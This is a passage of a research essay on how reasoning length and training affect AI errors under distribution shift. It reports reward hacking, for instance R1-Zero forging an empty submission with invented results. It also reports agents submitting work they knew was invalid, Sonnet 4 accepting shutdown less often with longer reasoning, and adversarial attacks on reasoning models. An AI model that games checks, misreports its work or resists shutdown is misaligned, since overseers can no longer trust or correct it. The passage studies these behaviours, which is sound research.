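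Reasoning longer works differently because it can raise or lower $p$ itself. In *ReasonLab* (2026), turning reasoning on raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 12.74 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added only 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families. One reason is that the models used just 7% to 20% of their allowed tokens at the medium setting. A study that varies the limit without measuring how much the model wrote may therefore show little about longer reasoning.

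### Why long answers are wrong more often

Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), answers with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning were right over 80% of the time, and those with more than 1,024 tokens less than 30%. Harder questions also take longer, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors.

The same problem affects graphs that show accuracy falling as a model reasons for longer. Suppose a model is working on four problems and would currently answer three correctly. It then finishes two of those three. It would answer one of the two remaining problems correctly, so accuracy on unfinished problems has fallen from 75% to 50% without any answer getting worse.

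Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separated the two effects by following the same attempts over time. Every 512 tokens, they branched off a copy of the attempt and made it answer immediately, while the original continued undisturbed. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the answer at $T$ tokens is correct and 0 otherwise, let $\tau$ be the length at which the attempt ends, and let $M(T)$ be the accuracy of attempts still running at $T$. For a later point $T'$,

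$$M(T')-M(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T')-A(T)\mid \tau\ge T']}_{\text{answers changing}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid \tau\ge T']-\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid \tau\ge T]}_{\text{attempts finishing}}.$$

Only the first term measures the effect of further reasoning on an answer, because it compares the same attempts at two points. The table gives the totals, in percentage points, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on competition mathematics.

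| Model | Change among unfinished attempts | Due to answers changing | Due to attempts finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every row, further reasoning improved the answers of attempts that were still running. The evidence is weaker for very long reasoning. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the smallest model's answers improved by 7.9 points, but the margin of error included a loss of 4.4 points.

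Models sometimes abandon correct answers. Zhou and colleagues took 379 cases where the 1.5B model already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer every time in 348 of the cases, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Stopping each attempt at the best possible moment, which would require knowing the correct answer, would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

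They also inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of these points. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, nearly as often as without the false correction. Here the extra reasoning usually repaired the inserted error, as a search should.

Other results suggest more harm. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a larger model, R1-32B, was 54.2% accurate when it naturally wrote 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% accurate when it wrote 12,000 to 16,000. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers forced the model to write more, which suggests that differences between problems don't explain the drop. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models finished 5.64 to 13.40 points below their highest measured accuracy,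 although most later steps changed nothing. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements may exaggerate this gap. Zhou's team tested models of at most 8 billion parameters, so its finding may not hold for larger ones.

### Training decides how much time a model can use

Developers usually limit how long a model may reason during reinforcement learning, because long attempts use a lot of compute. An attempt that reaches the limit without an answer receives no reward. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) found that the model continues to behave as if the limit applied after training, even when it is free to write more.

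In one experiment, Qwen3.5-4B was trained on mathematics with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then tested with different limits on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Tokens allowed in the test | Before this training | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Testing only at 8,000 tokens would show a large improvement but miss the loss at 64,000. When allowed 64,000 tokens, a version trained with a 4,000-token limit wrote about 5,000 on average, while the original model wrote 27,000. The researchers then deleted the trained version's final answers and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This made it write more but didn't improve its AIME score at 64,000 tokens, so the training had changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops.

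The loss was smaller on science and programming questions, where long reasoning seemed less necessary. All three models in the study were small, but the result still shows directly that a reasoning procedure can be amortized. A language model has to learn to use additional tokens, whereas KataGo's search algorithm uses additional simulations regardless of how many it ran in training.

Training a model to reason longer can help it on unfamiliar problems. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found that allowing longer reasoning during training kept improving results on unfamiliar problems after results on familiar ones had leveled off. The proposed explanation is that some shortcuts are harder to sustain when the model applies the same learned step many times. Other shortcuts may survive this repetition, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

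A language model may learn who taught a certain person but fail to answer whom that teacher taught. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) compares two remedies for this kind of failure. The more purely amortized one adds reversed and combined facts to the training data, while the other trains the model to recall facts and reason about them when it answers. The benefits of adding data did not carry over to new datasets, but the trained reasoning worked about as well there as on familiar ones. This is among the clearest evidence that reasoning can reduce the performance lost to a shift, though the model still needed training in how to reason about its knowledge.

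### Rotated letters and shifted positions

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) give the most pessimistic account. They trained language models from scratch on short strings of letters, so they could control exactly what the models had seen. One operation, F1, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other, F2, moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the final one.

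The models got the whole solution right every time on combinations from training. In one test, models trained to apply F1 twice, F1 then F2, and F2 then F1 had to apply F2 twice. They always wrote the intermediate string correctly but gave the correct final answer in only 0.01% of cases.

In one example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was given HUSP and told to apply F1 twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and answered HFCU rather than HUSP. The model accurately followed the procedure it had learned instead of the one the problem required. Although the answer is scored simply as an error, the failure is closer to the CoinRun agent running past the coin than to aimless behaviour.

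Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on strings of four letters failed completely on strings of three or five. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on two-step problems. Both then solved every two-step problem but almost none with one or three steps. Replacing, inserting or deleting a small share of the tokens in a question, which the researchers call 5% noise, reduced LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 100% to 32.3% and Qwen3-14B's from 100% to 9.96%.

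The researchers conclude that written reasoning reproduces patterns from training and fails even under moderate shifts. They support this with a bound on the expected error after a shift:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible error, and $\Delta$ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 (the same) to 1 (no overlap). The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. When none of the test problems occurred in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the middle term is $2B$. The bound therefore allows any test error from 0 to $B$, so it doesn't explain why the models failed.

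The experiments are also harsher than they may appear. In the most extreme test, models that had only ever seen F1 had to apply F2, and they could not have learned from their training what F2 meant. Models that always trained on four letters likewise had no reason to learn a rule for five. Adding about 1.5 new examples per 10,000 was generally enough for a model to adapt quickly to an unseen operation. Zhao's team regards this as a patch, but under Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, such quick tuning would be a sign that the model was already nearly capable.

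This study shows that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general procedure. It provides little evidence about whether longer reasoning helps, because the solutions had only a few steps and the models didn't get more time on the same shifted problem.

### Puzzles that grow until every model fails

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) made puzzles larger instead of changing their rules. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper compared pairs of similar models, one with long reasoning and one without, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3.

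On small puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as or better than models with it, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the models with long reasoning did clearly better. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both, though long reasoning raised the size at which this happened. The researchers took this collapse as evidence of a fundamental limit.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which its human author credits mostly to Claude Opus, disputes that conclusion. It argues that some of the puzzles had no solution, that the scoring counted output limits as reasoning failures, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. A Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, listing the solution for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, although a few lines of code could generate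 it.

The objection weakens the claim about a fundamental limit, but models still have trouble producing long lists of moves reliably. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve the 10-disk puzzle without an error in about 36% of attempts, and the 15-disk puzzle almost never. Ross and Bagnell described this compounding of errors for imitators, and it also applies to a model that reads its own output.

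Researchers disagree about why longer reasoning breaks down. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two explanations, the difficulty of each step and the limited capacity of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it refers back to earlier text. It also cites a finding that wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more switches between approaches than right ones. The switching suggests that models abandon promising approaches too early, though harder problems might also cause more switching.

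### When reasoning starts from the wrong cue

Language models do worse on some problems when they reason longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. In one task, the model has to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect without reasoning but fell to about 85–90% with long reasoning.

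The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. They asked for more or less reasoning, which only modestly changed how much the models wrote, and they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When questions included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1 got 70% of its shortest answers right and 30% of its longest. Because the ranking compares answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap. But an earlier mistake might still have caused an answer to run long. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on this task.

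Another version imitated famous puzzles. One question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, since the question describes a single room. Models often wrote that the problem resembled the birthday paradox and began the elaborate calculation that the paradox requires. Adding more irrelevant statements raised o3's accuracy, apparently because the puzzle became less recognisable.

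This resembles the lander whose list of cases could call a route planner. A superficial cue selects the wrong routine, and with more computation the model only continues that routine. It can reason competently and still solve the wrong problem.

When Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from their habits, more reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Outside information again helped, since including examples of other students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

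Gema and colleagues found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests, and results varied greatly between models even on the tasks the team had designed. Their work therefore shows that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how often. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tests reasoning about other people's beliefs, also reports mixed results. Changing the reasoning effort of GPT models made almost no difference, while limiting the length of an open model's reasoning improved its results.

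Longer reasoning also changed what one model said about its own preferences. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and most other safety tests showed no clear trend. Claude often questioned whether the preference it described was real, so these answers are weak evidence of a goal that would guide its actions. The "Hot Mess" study addresses the separate question of whether such errors vary from run to run.

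### More computation against adversarial prompts

An adversary can also create a shift by writing prompts meant to make a model break its instructions. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against a range of attacks. Attacks generally succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models had no training against these attacks, so additional reasoning alone made the difference. There were important exceptions, including some attacks designed for reasoning models.

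*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see it. One plausible reason is that longer reasoning is more likely to include something the model shouldn't reveal.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that computation helps more when the components of an attack resemble the training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained the most from reasoning. This suggests that reasoning builds on what a model has learned about handling attacks but can't fully replace it. Search similarly gave KataGo only partial protection.

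### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that people can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how efficiently the player uses its actions as well as on whether it finishes, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the player solved few games.

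When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Both models could already reason at length. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games and manages its memory).

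These results show that language models can handle some unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for the same model at six levels of reasoning effort, which helps isolate the effect of reasoning. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories.

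| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model scored 27.5 points higher at maximum reasoning effort than at none, so reasoning probably helped. But it scored worse at low effort than at none, and changing the harness raised its score by 61.5 points even at the lowest setting. Trouble keeping track of what it had learned seems to have caused much of the model's difficulty, and additional reasoning may have partly compensated for this.

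The model also used considerable computation with reasoning set to "none". It wrote notes and responded over many turns, and in the standard harness this setting cost $49,791, almost twice as much as maximum effort. The table therefore compares reasoning settings within one system, but it can't separate the effect of reasoning from all the other thinking the system does during a game.

The improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra is even harder to explain because the models differ in their training. The newer model may have learned better ways to explore or practised on similar games. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone how much each change contributed. To find out, they would need to test versions of one model with and without the relevant training, using the same harness and amount of computation.

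Work outside OpenAI shows how much a harness, the software around a model, can contribute to performance. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) found that a harness could produce a substantial fraction of the performance on ARC-AGI-1 without any benchmark-specific training. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100% for Tycho, a system that can write a world model as a program, try to disprove it, and use it to plan. Another entry, Retrodict, must show that a proposed rule explains everything recorded so far before using an action to test it. Both systems check the language model's proposals against the game's history. Because these games are public, the scores aren't directly comparable with those on ARC Prize's restricted set.

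Astra built similar tools when another harness let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a second program to compare its predictions with what happened. Although Astra is a language model that chooses each token through a learned mapping, it had built an explicit planner for a game it didn't know. ARC Prize therefore treats that harness's results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

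## Are the errors of reasoning models random or consistent?

A reasoning model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these cases. A model pursuing an unintended goal should mostly err in the same direction, whereas the erratic behaviour people expect from amortized policies on unfamiliar inputs should vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of several models' error was consistent and how much varied between runs in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

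The idea began with an informal survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the study. He recruited 14 scientists he knew to list and rank 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. One group ranked them by intelligence and another by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He inferred that a very capable AI might be less likely to pursue one wrong goal relentlessly than many researchers fear.

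He regards the survey as a pilot. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. People may also find it harder to recognise a smarter creature's goals, so a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because raters understand fewer of the crow's actions.

### Two models that are wrong half the time

The 2026 study replaced opinions with a measurement. The researchers gave a model the same question many times, then compared its answers with the correct one and with the model's own average answer. For each question $i$,

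$$\text{Error}_i = \text{Bias}_i^2 + \text{Variance}_i, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across many models trained on different data, but here the model stays fixed. Its answers vary because it samples its words at random and, on some tests, because the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt.

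One can write each answer to a four-option multiple-choice question as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The squared distance between two different answers is then 2. Suppose two models each answer two questions 30 times, and option A is correct for both questions. The consistent model always picks A on the first question and B on the second. The erratic model picks A 15 times on each question, and B, C and D five times each.

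| Model | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 67% |

Both models get 30 of their 60 answers wrong, so their error rates are equal. Asking the consistent model the second question again won't help, but a majority vote over the erratic model's answers would get both questions right.

In this version of the measure, a model that guessed at random among the four options would have an incoherence of only 50%, because its average answer would still be far from the correct one. The main results use a different version, which measures the distance between probability distributions, but both versions show the same general patterns.

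### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models are well behind the current ones. The tasks included answering science questions (GPQA), answering general knowledge questions (MMLU) and working as an agent to fix problems in real software (SWE-bench). The models also answered questions about matters such as being switched off.

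The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. On SWE-bench, they recorded which software tests each attempt passed, so a model that always failed the same tests had high bias, and one that failed different tests each time had high variance.

| What changed | Performance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which models reason longer | Lower | Higher |
| Longer attempts at the same question | About the same | Much higher |
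| A larger reasoning budget | Higher | Slightly lower, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Larger Qwen3 models, easy questions | Higher | Lower |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest questions | Higher | Similar or higher |

The link between greater length and less consistent errors was the most robust result. It appeared for reasoning length on the question sets and for the number of actions on SWE-bench. The researchers also split the attempts at each question or software task into those longer and shorter than its median length. The two halves had similar accuracy, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

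The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models performed better at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so variance made up a larger share of their error, although this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. In a blog post revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

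In one of the most extreme examples, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, so any single answer would have been poor evidence of a stable preference.

Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. For each GPQA question, 320 answers were sampled from o4-mini and combined up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number combined, while bias stayed the same. This works for questions, but an agent can't average an irreversible action, such as deleting a file, over several attempts.

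### Networks that imitate an optimizer

The study also includes an experiment on amortized policies that imitate search. The researchers wrote an optimizer that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b).$$

The position $x$ consists of four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point, and the matrix $A$ sets the bowl's shape. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so the steepest way down often doesn't point straight at the bottom. At each step the optimizer moves 0.005 units in the steepest downhill direction. This search is very local because it never compares whole routes.

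The researchers recorded 20,000 of the optimizer's runs, each 4,096 steps long, and used them to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each one received the current position as a string of digits and learned to write the optimizer's next step as another string. It therefore imitated the optimizer directly, as AlphaZero's policy network imitates the results of a search. In testing, each network started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

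Larger networks predicted single steps better and followed the optimizer's path for longer. Incoherence rose during the run for every network size, but it levelled off earlier in the smallest networks, which left the path and got stuck. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so variance made up most of the error in the larger networks' final position. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

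The first half of that conclusion is open to doubt. A small network that gets stuck halfway to its target has a large bias, but this doesn't mean it had the wrong target. Critics of the study argued that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by pursuing a different goal.

The variance also means something different here than it does for the language models. The networks always output their most probable digits, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical, and all the variance must come from differences between starting points. Suppose a network always stops one unit short of the bottom, on whichever side it started. If the starting points lie evenly around the bowl, its average final position is at the bottom. The measured bias would then be zero and the incoherence 100%, even though the error is completely predictable.

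The experiment still supports part of the expectation about amortized policies. The networks' errors compounded, as Ross and Bagnell described for imitators, and making the networks larger delayed this problem but did not remove it.

### Criticisms of the measure

Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence", which suggests more than the ratio measures. The ratio can rise even when a model's bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 0.10 to 0.01 in a larger model and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.03, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although the model's answers vary much less. A program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an incoherence of zero, because its answers don't vary.

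The researchers accept the point about the broken program and say they wanted to study the type of error separately from its frequency. They now call the measure "error-incoherence" and concede that parts of their original blog post overstated what the results imply for very capable AI. But they maintain that a high share of variance in the errors would be good news even in a powerful model, because a model that pursued an unintended goal in one run would be less likely to pursue the same goal in the next. This offers some reassurance if harm requires many runs to work together, but much less if one run can do serious damage.

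Critics also said that AI companies are working hard to make their models coherent over long tasks. The researchers replied that the companies are trying to reduce total error, which leaves open whether the remaining errors will be consistent. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, because a model can become much more reliable while its rare failures still vary.

The evidence that longer reasoning itself makes errors less consistent is fairly weak. Differences between questions may only reflect their difficulty, as the researchers acknowledge. Comparing attempts at the same question removes that problem, but a question may have only one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long one can. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model made them.

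Changing the reasoning budget comes closer to testing cause and effect. Larger budgets usually made errors slightly more consistent, whereas naturally long attempts had less consistent errors. The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself. A better test would follow the same attempts, as Zhou and colleagues did for accuracy, and measure whether their answers diverge as the reasoning continues.

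Another objection is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, never look for a fact that would have changed its decision, or consider everything relevant and still choose badly. One critic proposed separating these causes by repeating the instruction just before the decision, then by giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that remained after both changes would more likely reflect a problem with the agent's goals. The critic also guessed that lost instructions explain most of the incoherence in long tasks, but neither this guess nor the proposed method has been tested.

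It is also unclear how much a benchmark error reveals about a model's goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but probably because it has a false belief about chemistry. A model with a hidden goal might answer every question correctly during testing, leaving no error to divide into bias and variance. The researchers replied that a deceptive model would count as high bias because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. That would be true once the model acted on its goal, but the measurement can't provide a warning before then. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a well-defined correct answer limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

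### Hard questions and unfamiliar ones

None of the study's tasks was designed to test distribution shift. GPQA and SWE-bench are difficult, but difficult problems may still resemble many of those in training. In the optimizer experiment, the bowl stays the same throughout, so the only shift comes from the network's own errors.

A simple change to that experiment would probably reverse its result. Suppose the researchers moved the bottom of the bowl by one unit after training. The real optimizer calculates the slope at every step, so it would go to the new bottom. The imitator receives only its position and would keep heading for the old bottom. If its final positions had a variance of 0.01 around that point, the change would look like this:

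| Location of the bottom | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Moved by one unit | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

The network would behave the same way in both rows. Its errors would become consistent because the shift moved the bottom away from the place the network had learned to reach. A larger network would follow the old path more accurately, so it would miss the new bottom with even less variation.

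The CoinRun agent and the models Zhao and colleagues trained on rotated letters fit this pattern, since repeated runs of either would probably show high bias. So the finding that long tasks produce varied errors doesn't mean errors after a shift will vary too. To find out, researchers would need to measure bias and variance for the same model before and after the shift.

### Exploiting flawed rules

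Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second part was small in their tasks, where the correct answers were mostly clear. They worry that it will dominate if training eventually eliminates the other errors.

In some experiments, researchers give a model a task whose scoring contains a deliberate loophole, then record how often the model exploits it instead of doing the task. Exploiting the loophole is called specification gaming or reward hacking. In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues reported this behaviour in reasoning models playing chess, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1. Later studies have used more varied tasks and compared related models with and without reasoning training.

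In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, the model has to complete a series of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the scoring program and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

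The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and sometimes other training as well. The second model's exploitation rate was 32% to 170% higher than the first's. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. Across the pairs, exploitation rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the reinforcement learning used coding problems, so the models may have learned similar tricks during training.

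Some of the increase may reflect ability. The models without this training had more trouble making progress in the complicated settings, so they may not have gotten far enough to find loopholes to exploit.

Changing how long a trained model reasoned had a weaker effect. All six models exploited the rules more often at high effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced exploitation. With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models exploited the rules at least as often as at any other level. These results suggest that training a model to reason matters more than how long it reasons in a particular run.

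*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks that they could complete honestly with their tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but R1-Zero then learned mainly through reinforcement learning. All their later training differs, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning or reasoning as the cause.

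In one run, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report how well it worked. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never opened the file containing the trained model. R1-Zero then submitted an empty file along with invented results, explaining that it was prioritising a valid submission because time was short. Explicit reasons of this kind appeared in 72% of the exploits Thaman recorded across all the models.

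Training doesn't always lead models to exploit loopholes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0%, although models with rates near zero exploited loopholes more often when the tasks became harder. Closing some loopholes reduced exploitation by 87.7% without lowering the success rate.

The most capable agents can also exploit shortcuts often. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks, seven frontier agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts about the validity of the work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which uses coding tasks that no program can pass honestly, reports that stronger models generally cheat more. Both benchmarks measure what agents do when a shortcut is available, so their rates don't show how often agents exploit shortcuts in ordinary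 work.

The bias and variance formula can be applied to these rates too. Count an exploit as 1 and honest work as 0, and suppose a model exploits a task in a fraction $p$ of its runs. The squared bias is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and

$$\text{Incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p.$$

If R1-Zero exploited each task in 13.9% of runs, its incoherence would be about 86%. If it always exploited some tasks and never exploited others, its incoherence would be zero. The overall exploit rate could be the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

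Even at 86%, each exploit would still be purposeful, because finding out what a script checks and forging a file to satisfy it takes several well-chosen steps. High incoherence means that runs differ from one another, but each run may still be competent. The measure therefore can't separate capability failure from goal misgeneralization, which differ in what the agent does within a run.

Reasoning seems to make errors more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others. On hard questions with clear answers, longer attempts produce more varied answers, although a larger budget makes them slightly more consistent. When the rules contain a loophole, models trained to reason exploit it more often, so more of their runs go wrong in the same way. By the formula above, if the exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% on every task, incoherence would fall from 99% to 86%. One plausible reason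 for the difference between tasks is that training on correct answers doesn't reward wrong answers to science questions, while passing a flawed check may resemble what earned reward in training.

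## What agents in use have done in unfamiliar situations

Researchers planted the loopholes in the reward hacking tests. Agents that run businesses or work through long technical evaluations also fail in ways nobody planned, and a few of these failures have detailed public records. Most of the records come from simulations and internal testing, where someone kept a full log, rather than from ordinary customer use.

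### How a vending business derails

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email, and told a second agent when to fill the machine. The individual tasks are easy, so the test mostly measures whether a model can keep doing them. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

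| Who ran the machine | Average final net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, one attempt | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Sonnet earned the most on average, but in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it failed to stock the machine. It treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, so its instructions to fill the machine failed. It also misstated the condition for ending the business as ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days without paying the $2 fee. Sonnet wrote urgent emails to a nonexistent executive team and declared the business closed. When the fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

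Each of these emails would be fairly sensible if the business had suffered a system failure. The agent's picture of its situation was wrong, like the map of the planner who got stuck at the barrier in the corridor. The agent's own mistake, rather than any outside change, led it into circumstances that its training probably covered poorly, as Ross and Bagnell described for imitators. When its actions failed, it tried new ones but kept the false belief, and models rarely recovered from loops like this.

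In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock carefully and noticed that it sold more at weekends. So it had no stable goal of closing businesses, and much of its error would count as incoherence by Hägele and colleagues' measure. Rewarded cheating doesn't explain the breakdowns, because the agent gained nothing from them. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's memory for recent text filled up, which suggests that forgetting wasn't the main cause.

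In real shops, people can also talk to the agent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines run by six language models, with over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, also worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

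Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula that turns prices into sales, whereas office staff can argue and make requests. If the staff talked the agent into these purchases, it may have been competent at pleasing them at the shop's expense, which would be closer to goal misgeneralization than to a capability failure. The list of purchases alone doesn't show which kind of failure this was.

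### Newer vending agents

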